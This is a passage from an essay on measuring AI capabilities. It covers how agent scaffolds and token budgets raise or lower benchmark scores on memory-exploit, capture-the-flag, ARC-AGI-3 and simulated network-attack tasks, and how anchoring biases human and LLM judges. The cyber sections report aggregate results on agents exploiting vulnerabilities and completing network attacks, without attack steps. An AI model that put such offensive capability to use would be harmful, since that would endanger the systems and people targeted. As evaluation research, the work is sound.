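|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

With repeated attempts alone, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20, and all of its successes were partial. With the scaffold, it scored 0.71 in a single attempt. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools, which fits Glazunov and Brand's observation that smaller models struggled to chain several tool calls. But the small models also struggled partly because the prompt never mentioned a vulnerability. Adding a sentence that told Gemini 1.5 Flash to find and exploit one raised its score over 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

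Naptime's gain on CyberSecEval 2's other memory tests, from 0.24 to 0.76, is harder to interpret. The 0.24 came from a different model than the 0.76, which was scored by GPT-4 Turbo, a model that had scored 0.16 in Meta's paper. Glazunov and Brand had also added a tool that detects memory errors more consistently, and this alone doubled GPT-4 Turbo's single-attempt score to 0.32. They then found that many problems had an unintended easy solution. With that solution removed and the error-detecting tool used in every run, Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 0.26 to 0.32 in a single attempt and from 0.32 to 0.55 over 20 attempts.

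The second case is InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 capture-the-flag tasks at high-school level. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 tasks (29%), the benchmark's creators had reported 40 of 100 for GPT-4, and the EnIGMA project had reached 72 of 100 with specially designed interactive tools. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) at Palisade Research then solved 81 of 85 (95%) with well-known methods. The model could see its whole history instead of the last five steps, had common hacking tools and more turns, reasoned before each action, wrote a plan partway through, and made up to five attempts at each task.

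The 29% and 95% scores are not directly comparable, because the teams used different models, numbers of attempts and sets of tasks. Palisade left out 15 tasks, mostly because they needed internet resources that were unavailable. Even if all 15 counted as failures, Palisade's score would be 81%. A cleaner comparison uses the same model, GPT-4o, with both agent designs. It solved 43 of the 85 tasks in ten attempts with the old design and 79 in five attempts with the new one, a gain of 42 percentage points.

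The gain came from several components. Turtayev and colleagues changed one thing at a time in their best agent. It solved eight fewer tasks without a feature that forced the model to write well-formed commands, three fewer without the plan, and three fewer without the additional software packages. A more complex scaffold that explored several branches in parallel didn't beat the simpler design.

Some of the improvement may not carry over to new tasks. Palisade refined its agent by studying runs on the same benchmark used to score it, whereas METR had held its test tasks back. The agent also sometimes guessed the hidden text from a different task, which suggests parts of the benchmark were in the model's training data. When the researchers asked an agent to submit answers without solving the tasks, it got nine right, although seven of those tasks looked easy.

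Both teams picked benchmarks whose published scores seemed too low, so these cases are not a fair sample of capability tests. Their starting points also explain much of the difference from METR's 8 points. METR began with a trained model in a working agent, while Meta's format ruled out reasoning and testing.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A recent model can still show a gap of this size when the scaffold discards information that the task requires. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions. According to the paper that introduced it, the score for each level is found by dividing a human baseline number of actions by the number the model took, then squaring the result. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Later levels also count for more, and in a five-level game the last two make up 60% of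 the score. Forgetting the rules partway through a game therefore lowers a model's score a lot.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two headline scores for the model, 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% on its Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness is a minimal scaffold that works the same way for every company's models. It keeps the model's visible replies, where the model can write notes, but discards private reasoning after each action and drops the oldest turns when the history gets too long. The Provider Adapter uses features that each developer designed for its own models. For Astra, it keeps private reasoning from one action to the next and summarises old turns instead of deleting them.

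The two headline scores also come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so it is better to compare scores from the same setting.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap is 36 points at the maximum setting and 45 at the high setting. Higher spending doesn't explain it, since the run at the maximum setting cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter and $26,000 with the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little, possibly because a model without private reasoning puts its working into the visible reply, where the harness preserves it.

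ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models under identical conditions, and thinks a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The Provider Adapter score is more informative for an evaluator who wants to know what a released model can do, because ordinary users have those features too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex both retain reasoning and summarise long conversations.

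OpenAI published that post in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. On the benchmark's public games, the model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on the two features. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use a common scaffold, but it means a low score can reflect the scaffold as much as the model.

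Comparing scores from different harnesses leads to the opposite mistake, overestimating a model's lead. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra's best result was 62.7%. Astra's lead on that harness was still very large, but it was 55 points rather than 92.

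Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tested which part of the scaffold causes the gap. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games, where the two scaffolds gave scores 63 points apart. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them, while keeping the Standard harness's invitation to take notes, closed 86% of the gap without any stored private reasoning. Without that invitation, summaries closed only 43%, and restoring the private reasoning closed the rest. Notes and stored reasoning may therefore partly substitute for each other. The estimates are rough because he ran each configuration only once per game.

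### When a different scaffold changes little

In February, METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with two company-built coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5. Companies put a great deal of work into their coding agents, so a test with a plain scaffold might badly understate what a model can do. The comparison used METR's time-horizon measurements, which estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time.

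Neither Claude Code nor Codex did measurably better than METR's own scaffolds. METR recalculated the results on many random resamples of its data. Claude Code beat METR's simple ReAct loop in 50.7% of them, and Codex beat Triframe, METR's other scaffold, in only 14.5%. Triframe has copies of the model propose and rate actions before it carries one out.

METR looked for faults that could have lowered the commercial products' scores. It read runs in which they did much worse, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of spaces or line breaks. It also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, which barely changed the preliminary estimate. METR still calls its connections to the two products rough, and thinks that GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, might do better in Codex, though probably not more than twice as well. Both products are built mainly for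 people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering more help, although there was no user.

Other researchers report a large advantage for Claude Code with the same model. In scores cited in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 got 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code. Both findings can be right, because the gain from a new scaffold depends on the tasks and on how good the old scaffold was. Chance may also contribute to the difference between the findings, since repeated runs of an unchanged agent give different scores.

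In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent (a minimal scaffold with only a command line), then repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much results vary by chance. On 45 hard software tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning the same scaffold. No scaffold was consistently best. On a larger set of 445 tasks, scores with Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 percentage points across four models.

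*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found something similar with three models and three scaffolds. The choice of task explained 32% of the variance in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The effects of model and scaffold are larger than these percentages suggest. If about half of the attempts succeed, the standard deviation in success rate is about 8 percentage points between models and roughly 3 between scaffolds. In investment banking, *BankerToolBench* (2026) reports that the scaffold affected the quality of the work only modestly but had a large effect on how long it took.

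### Where the scaffold decides the result

Scaffolds may have large effects in some cases and small effects in others because they matter most when they withhold something the model can't replace. Lencevicius tested this by showing a model a fact early in a simulated task, removing it from the visible history, and asking for it later. The model succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again, but in only 15 of 200 when it couldn't, about what guessing would achieve. It also succeeded every time when it had the full history. A small model from another company showed the same contrast.

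An agent working on software can usually reopen a file or rerun a test, so losing part of its history is more likely to slow it down than to make it fail. In a game without instructions, what the model has worked out about the rules may exist only in its earlier reasoning. This would explain why the same kind of change that moves ARC-AGI-3 scores by tens of points has little effect on many coding tests. Summaries don't always help, though. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that compressing an agent's history could lower its score when the task was to write a whole software repository.

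Hu and colleagues also found that the effect of a better scaffold depends on the model and the task. They compared ten models in mini-SWE-agent and the more complex OpenCode. For fixing reported faults in existing code, the more complex scaffold helped stronger models less. On larger, open-ended projects, only the more capable models reliably benefited from it. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a study by Starace with a similar result on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by up to 28 points, and the most capable model gained the most on the harder questions. A plain scaffold may therefore hide more of a new model's ability on the difficult, open-ended work that matters most for assessing risk.

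However, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that more complex scaffolds weren't reliably better at software repair, where GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. A faulty connection between the scaffold and the benchmark can affect the score more than the scaffold's design. Liu and Han cite a comparison in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a complete one.

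A scaffold that works extremely well on some tasks may do nothing for others. The creators of ARC-AGI-3 hired researchers to build scaffolds around three of its public games and then tried them on the rest. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and stayed at 0% on another. Such a scaffold contains some of its builders' understanding of the games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on the public games for a scaffold deliberately filled with human knowledge.

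The best scaffold can change from one model to its direct successor. In Liu and Han's tests on the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did worst in OpenCode, solving 19 tasks compared with 21 to 23 in the other two scaffolds. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, did best in OpenCode, solving 27 in both runs compared with 20 to 24 in the others. The older model's deficit was small enough to be chance, but an evaluator who dropped OpenCode because of it would have missed the newer model's highest score.

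## What is anchoring, and are expert judges prone to it?

Last year's result is evidence about this year's model, so an evaluator has good reason to consult earlier scores. Anchoring is the error of giving such numbers too much weight. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, in laboratories and among professionals.

### The wheel of fortune and the anchoring index

The best-known demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw the number 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce the effect.

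Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to measure such effects. Their anchoring index divides the difference between the median estimates by the difference between the anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means estimates moved as far as the anchor did. To make results comparable across questions, Jacowitz and Kahneman set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of estimates from a separate group that saw no anchor.

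The index is easy to interpret if people blend the anchor with what they already believe:

estimate = w × anchor + (1 − w) × prior belief

The estimates of two groups with the same beliefs but different anchors will then differ by w times the distance between the anchors, so the index equals w. A wheel of fortune carries no information about the United Nations, so the correct weight is zero and all of the 0.36 is error. An earlier benchmark score deserves some weight, so if the correct weight is 0.3 and an evaluator gives it 0.5, only the extra 0.2 is anchoring.

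*Incorporating the Irrelevant* (Chapman and Johnson, 2000) explains that most anchoring experiments use irrelevant numbers because any influence they have is a bias. Nobody knows how much weight last year's score should get, so anchoring is much harder to demonstrate in an evaluation team than in a laboratory.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. Another group saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently worked out the first few steps and then extrapolated too little, so the group that started with the smaller numbers underestimated by more.

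Probabilities can act as anchors too. Tversky and Kahneman cite a study by Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, replacing the marble each time. The chance of winning is 52%, but most people preferred a bet with a 50% chance. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from the 10% and adjusting too little for the repeated tries. The same mistake could lead someone to underestimate how often a model with a low success rate will succeed when many people use it.

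### Two explanations

Tversky and Kahneman explained anchoring as insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards a more plausible answer and stop too soon. Someone who starts at 65% moves down until 45% seems possible, while someone who starts at 10% moves up until 25% does. If people stop when they reach the near edge of the range they find plausible, anchoring should be stronger when that range is wide. If they stop because thinking takes effort, extra time, payment and warnings should weaken anchoring, and distraction should strengthen it.

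The main rival explanation, which psychologists call selective accessibility, is that an anchor changes which evidence comes to mind. A person who considers whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C thinks of warm days, and those memories raise the estimate. This account predicts that an anchor will bring related ideas to mind and will have less influence on estimates of a different quantity. It also predicts that thinking of evidence against the anchor will reduce its effect more than trying harder will.

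Chapman and Johnson's review describes several experiments that tested these predictions. After the question about Germany, people who had seen an anchor of 20°C were faster to recognise words such as "hot" and "sun", while those who had seen 5°C were faster with "cold" and "snow". An anchor for the height of the Brandenburg Gate strongly affected estimates of its height but had much less effect on estimates of its width, although both were in metres. When people valued apartments, a high anchor led them to spend more time looking at good features, and a low anchor at bad ones.

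In a more direct test, anchoring weakened when participants had to think of a reason why the anchor might be wrong. Having to think of a reason in its favour made no difference, which suggests that they had already been thinking of such reasons.

Another result suggests that adjustment doesn't fully explain anchoring. In Jacowitz and Kahneman's experiment, 15% of the group without anchors gave estimates above the high anchor. When other participants were asked only whether the true value was higher or lower than that anchor, far more than 15% said higher. The anchor had influenced them before they had any estimate to adjust.

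Paying or warning participants also did little to reduce anchoring in most of the early studies. Chapman and Johnson therefore thought the evidence for adjustment was limited and favoured selective recall. They also considered a simpler explanation, that participants assume an experimenter wouldn't mention a number without a reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because people's estimates of when Attila the Hun was defeated shifted towards numbers taken from their own phone numbers.

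Later replications have weakened both explanations, so psychologists know much more about when anchoring occurs than about why. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested whether people with less time give estimates closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. They recommend discarding the current adjustment model, although they still think a different version of it is the most promising way forward. They also cite a 2019 paper by Harris and colleagues that reports failures to replicate a key result of the selective-recall theory.

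### How large is the effect?

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person in one group would give a higher estimate than about 80% of the other group. It also found extensive publication bias (studies with striking results were more likely to be published), but the effect remained large after correcting for this.

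About 94% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to what will happen in a new setting. Effects were smaller or absent when the anchor was random, concerned a different kind of quantity, or appeared nearby without any comparison. Obviously useless numbers, like the one in the famous wheel of fortune experiment, seem to be relatively weak anchors.

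An earlier test score has three features associated with stronger anchoring: it is on the same scale as the new score, it measures the same kind of thing, and evaluators have reason to think it is relevant. The last of these also justifies some of the score's influence, so a strong influence wouldn't by itself show a large error.

Researchers still disagree about whether incentives reduce anchoring. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* associates them with smaller effects, but it compares studies that differ in many other ways. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* tested the question more directly in a preregistered experiment (one whose plan is fixed in advance) with 1,968 participants. Incentives had little or no effect. Mental distraction and more extreme anchors increased anchoring, while less informative anchors and deliberate attempts to counter the bias reduced it. The experiment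 is better evidence about cause and effect, so high stakes alone seem unlikely to protect an evaluation team.

Anchoring may also depend on how people answer. It disappeared in two of the studies by Röseler and colleagues, in which participants used a visual scale or chose between two options instead of giving a number.

### Experts who judge one case after another

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent anchoring. Chapman and Johnson cite Northcraft and Neale's 1987 study of property valuation as evidence that experts are no less susceptible than amateurs. In law, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants in a 2021 meta-analysis. Anchors shifted numerical decisions by 0.58 standard deviations in studies that had a control group. The researchers found signs of publication bias, and only preliminary evidence that legal expertise changes the size of the effect.

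Most of these studies present a single number before a single judgement, but evaluators judge one model after another, so their own recent decisions could become anchors. Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley (2022), in *AI-Moderated Decision-Making*, looked for this effect in 26,174 decisions by 117 academics who reviewed applications to a graduate programme at a large American university. The number of applications a reviewer had judged since last recommending someone had a correlation of −0.25 with the reviewer's next decision, so reviewers tended to be less likely to recommend the next applicant after a long run of rejections.

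Echterhoff and colleagues interpret the correlation as a sign of anchoring, but its direction is confusing. Their opening example is a reviewer who sees many weak applicants and then admits a borderline one because they look good by comparison. This is a contrast effect, which would produce a positive correlation, whereas a negative one fits better with reviewers repeating their recent decisions.

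The negative correlation could also arise without any influence from one decision to the next. Suppose one reviewer recommends half of all applicants, another recommends a tenth, and both ignore their earlier decisions. The stricter reviewer will have longer runs of rejections and fewer recommendations, so when their decisions are combined, longer runs will be associated with fewer recommendations. The reviewers also chose the order in which they read the files, so they may have read similar applications one after another.

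The team found a similar correlation, −0.22, when 90 online workers read product reviews in random order and said whether they were interested in each product. Random order removes the problem of similar files appearing together, but some workers may still have been harder to please than others. When an algorithm chose which review to show next, the workers' answers agreed with the original star ratings about 7% more often. This is better evidence, and it suggests that order matters, at least for quick judgements about products. The researchers didn't try the algorithm on real admissions because of ethical concerns.

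### Do reviewers stick to their first scores?

Scientific peer review is a closer parallel to repeated testing, since a reviewer scores a paper, learns something new and can then revise the score. Reviewers at computer science conferences seldom change their scores much after authors reply to their criticisms. At NeurIPS 2016, about 10% of reviews changed in score. Anchoring could explain this, but the replies might also have been unconvincing.

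Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, ran a randomised trial to separate these possibilities. They recruited 108 researchers, mostly PhD students in computer science, to review a fake paper. Half saw an animated graph in which the paper's method improved a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The others saw only the first frame, where the rating had reached just 2.23.

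After the second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault and asked them to reload the page. The page then showed the working graph, and the reviewers could change their scores. The authors were obviously not to blame for the fault, so the reviewers had no reason to punish them for it. Without anchoring, the revised scores should have matched those of the group that saw the full graph from the start.

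| Score | Frozen graph, first score | Frozen graph, revised score | Full graph throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation (1 to 4) | 1.91 | 2.39 | 2.35 |
| Overall (1 to 10) | 5.52 | 5.91 | 6.04 |

The revised scores did match, within the margin of error. The team compared the groups by the chance that a random reviewer from the full-graph group gave a higher score than a random reviewer from the other group, with ties split evenly. That chance was 0.49 for the revised evaluation scores and 0.50, meaning no difference, for the revised overall scores (p = 0.61 for both), so the trial found no significant evidence of anchoring.

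The result is weaker evidence against anchoring than it may look. The frozen graph had lowered the first overall scores only modestly, and the value of 0.59 narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. After revision, the 95% interval ran from 0.40 to 0.61, so much of the original difference could have remained. The evaluation score is a better test, since its initial value was 0.64 and the interval after revision ended at 0.59. Reviewers therefore probably adjusted somewhat, but they could still have adjusted too little.

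Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the trial may have been too small, because scores varied more than expected. They used only one paper, and some participants weren't sure whether even the larger improvement was important. Reviewers also had no colleagues watching, whereas at a real conference they might defend a first opinion to protect their reputation. The 13 less confident reviewers in the frozen-graph group gave lower revised scores than their counterparts, but such small groups can differ by chance.

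The trial also made it unusually easy for reviewers to correct their scores. They learned within minutes that a specific fault had affected their score, and they saw exactly what they had missed. An evaluator with an old benchmark score may not know that anything was wrong with it.

Other people's scores might influence a reviewer more than the reviewer's own. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues. Some of those changes may have been reasonable, since a colleague's opinion is evidence. They also cite a large trial at a machine-learning conference that found no herding in reviewers' discussions.

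### Physical constants

Published measurements of physical constants show a similar pattern over decades. In *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared past measured and recommended values with later, more accurate ones. New values tended to stay near earlier ones, and their error bars were consistently too narrow. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, with an error of 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so he was off by four times his stated error.

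Tversky and Kahneman describe the same overconfidence in laboratory studies. When people give a range that should contain the true answer 98% of the time, the answer falls outside it about 30% of the time. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best estimate and move too little in either direction to set the limits. A physicist who estimates the possible error in an experiment has to make a similar judgement about undiscovered faults.

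We can't establish from the historical record that anchoring was the cause, because physicists often shared methods, and therefore errors, and a careful scientist should give some weight to earlier measurements. But the speed of light doesn't change, so later physicists could discover that the old values were wrong. AI evaluators rarely get such a correction, because each new model has different abilities. They can't tell from a new model's high score that its predecessor's score was too low. Somebody would have to test the predecessor again.

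### AI models as judges

Evaluators increasingly use language models to grade other models' output, so an earlier score could influence a result even if no person sees that score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how an earlier score affects the grading of single outputs, a much narrower task than running a whole evaluation.

The researchers asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. The texts were summaries, code reviews, creative writing and factual answers. In the baseline condition, the judge saw only the task, the answer and the grading criteria. In a second condition, the prompt also described the answer as a revision. The anchored condition added an attempt number and a prior score to that description. The prior score was a random number below 4, the threshold for acceptance, so it contained no information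 about the text. The researchers tested each combination of model, text and condition 100 times at each of four randomness settings. Of the 192,000 attempted evaluations, 185,271 produced a valid score.

The table compares the anchored condition with the baseline. Cohen's d is the change in score divided by the typical spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in score (95% interval) | Cohen's d | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
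|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 (−1.139 to −0.245) | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 (−0.457 to −0.361) | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 (−0.326 to −0.221) | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 (−0.298 to −0.208) | −0.71 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 (−0.324 to −0.150) | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 (−0.130 to −0.001) | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 (−0.050 to −0.001) | −0.09 | +0.1 |
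| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 (−0.054 to 0.038) | −0.02 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight models gave significantly lower scores in the anchored condition, although the drops for Gemma and Llama 3.3 were very small and barely significant. Larger models were not consistently more resistant to anchoring. The average effect was weakest for code reviews, at −0.05 points, and ranged from −0.28 to −0.34 for the other types of text. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may behave differently.

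The design can't show how much of the drop came from the prior score itself, because the anchored prompt also gave the attempt number and described the answer as a revision. GPT-4.1's results suggest that those additions matter. For one piece of creative writing, it gave an average score of 5.00 at baseline, 4.80 when the prompt mentioned a revision, and 4.36 in the anchored condition. Changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference, whereas a higher number led to higher estimates in the wheel experiment. GPT-4.1 may have been reacting to any failing score, regardless of how low it was.

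When scoring a summary, GPT-4.1 behaved more like Tversky and Kahneman's participants. Its score rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the prior score, roughly comparable to an anchoring index of 0.27. Telling the model to disregard the earlier information removed this relationship but left the overall drop in scores unchanged. Kapetanovic and colleagues used only low prior scores, so their results don't show whether a high prior score would raise a judge's score.

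Other parts of the grading prompt can shift scores. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) identifies biases linked to the order of the grading criteria, the score labels, and the score attached to a reference answer.

Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on a practical task with known answers, checking whether messages from marketing campaigns followed the rules. For 222 messages an older model had classified wrongly, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it didn't see the earlier label and 11.3% when it did. For another 219 messages, the researchers supplied a label they knew was wrong, and accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. Of the 167 messages GPT-4.1 had classified correctly without a label, it switched to the wrong label on 17.

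## How does an earlier score shape the next evaluation?

Evaluators usually know how the previous model scored before they test a new one. This knowledge is useful, but it can keep the new score too low in three ways. A team may keep old settings so that scores stay comparable, keep using tasks that have become too easy, or stop improving a test once the score looks right. AISI has measured how much its old settings lower scores, and both AISI and METR have documented tasks becoming too easy for newer models. The claim that teams stop improving tests too early is still an inference.

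### What an earlier score is good for

Earlier scores help evaluators find faults in a test. If last year's model solved 60% of a set of tasks and this year's solves 20%, the test is probably broken and the evaluator should look for a bug. The comparison is less reliable for a single task, because newer models don't improve at everything. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

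Earlier scores can also improve an estimate when the new test is noisy. Suppose the trend in earlier scores predicts 48% for a new model, with a typical error of 6 points, and the new test gives 60%, with a typical error of 3. If the two errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, the best estimate is a weighted average with

weight on the prediction = e² / (e² + d²)

where e is the typical error of the new score and d is the typical error of the prediction. The weight here is 9/(9 + 36), or 0.2, which gives an estimate of 57.6%. An evaluator who settled on 54% would be giving the prediction a weight of 0.5, and the extra 0.3 would be anchoring.

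Weak elicitation breaks the assumption behind this formula because it makes the new score more likely to be too low than too high. Lowering the estimate from 60% to 57.6% is still a reasonable allowance for luck, but it doesn't correct for ability that the test missed. The test could have missed 20 points, and a weaker model's old score is no evidence that the shortfall is small.

Agreement between the old and new results can be even more misleading. If the new test had given 48%, as predicted, the match would count as confirmation under the formula and reduce the typical error from 3 points to 2.7. But if the same fault lowered both results, they aren't independent, and they could match exactly even though both were far too low.

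An earlier score can also go out of date even if the developer hasn't announced a new model. AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated network attacks, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anyone who relied on the first checkpoint's result would have underestimated the newer one, which has the same model name.

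### Keeping old settings so that scores stay comparable

A team can choose a sensible test setting for one model and then keep it for too long. In an invented example, a model scores 30% with a budget of 1 million tokens and 32% with 10 million. Because the larger budget adds only 2 points, the team reasonably adopts the smaller one for future tests. A year later, the next model scores 36% at 1 million tokens, and the team reports an advance of 6 points. At 10 million tokens, the new model would have scored 55%, an advance of 23 points.

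The team checked that 1 million tokens were enough for the older model and then assumed they would be enough for the newer one, so the error did not come from giving the old score too much weight. Raising the budget for only the new model would cause a different error. Comparing its 55% with the old 30% gives an advance of 25 points, but two of those points come from the extra tokens, so the older model also has to be rerun at the higher budget.

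A team that wants an unbroken record of scores has a practical reason to keep its settings unchanged, because rerunning old models under new settings costs money and is sometimes impossible. When METR (2026) moved its time-horizon measurements to a larger set of tasks in January, it produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 previously measured models. Of the rest, some were no longer publicly available, some, such as GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the scaffold, and some had been so far behind the best models of their time that they were unlikely to affect the trend.

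Cybersecurity testing has followed a pattern like the one in the invented example. In its work with Irregular, AISI pointed out that evaluators who limit tokens or turns implicitly assume that a larger budget wouldn't change the result much. This was roughly true for a long time. Many models stopped improving early because they lost track of their work, couldn't recover from mistakes or planned poorly over long tasks. The assumption began to fail with the models of November 2025, but by then low limits were standard.

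### AISI's cyber time horizons at two budgets

AISI's measurements show how much keeping a low token limit lowers estimates of a model's capability. They use the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model is estimated to complete four times out of five. AISI estimated task lengths by timing people on over a third of the tasks in its cyber suite and using experts' estimates for the others. It then ran each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and fitted a curve of success against task length. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

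AISI wrote in May that it kept the limit low to make results comparable over time, and that this understates what the best models can do. Even so, it had to revise its estimate of progress. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

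In July, AISI compared the horizons at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. The doubling times in the table are for models from the past year and come from The Decoder's report on AISI's results.

| Measurement | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon of one recent leading model | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| 80% horizon at the current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |
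| Doubling time of the frontier horizon | 67 to 91 days | 40 to 50 days |

The frontier horizon was about seven times as long with 20 times the tokens. AISI also found that the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so testing at the lower limit understated both the current level and the speed of progress.

The limit probably hid very little capability when these models first appeared. Doubling times of 80 and 50 days fall within the two ranges and differ by the 60% that AISI reports. Over a year, a horizon grows about 24-fold if it doubles every 80 days and about 158-fold if it doubles every 50 days. Dividing 2 hours by 24 and 14 hours by 158 gives roughly five minutes in both cases. If those trends held all year, the two budgets would have given almost the same horizon at the start and very different horizons at the end.

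The token limit explains only part of the revision. With the limit still at 2.5 million tokens, the estimated doubling time fell from 4.7 months to between two and three months as AISI added newer models and looked at a shorter period. Raising the limit then reduced the estimate to about a month and a half.

The 14-hour figure is also less certain than the 2-hour one. In May, the longest task in the suite took an expert 12 hours, so unless AISI has added longer tasks since, 14 hours is an extrapolation. But models may be able to use even more than the larger budget. AISI reports that the latest models scored higher with more than 100 million tokens. It also cites MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. In that test, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not.

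Researchers have measured the effect of keeping an old token budget, at least in cybersecurity, and AISI has documented why it kept one. AISI also stated the limit and warned that it lowered the results, so this isn't evidence of anchoring there. The danger is greater for a reader who sees "two hours" without the token budget and plans around that figure.

### Tasks that models have outgrown

A time horizon depends on failures as much as successes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation, which fits a logistic curve to a model's results and finds the task length at which predicted success is 50%. With task length on a logarithmic scale, the curve can be written as

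p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

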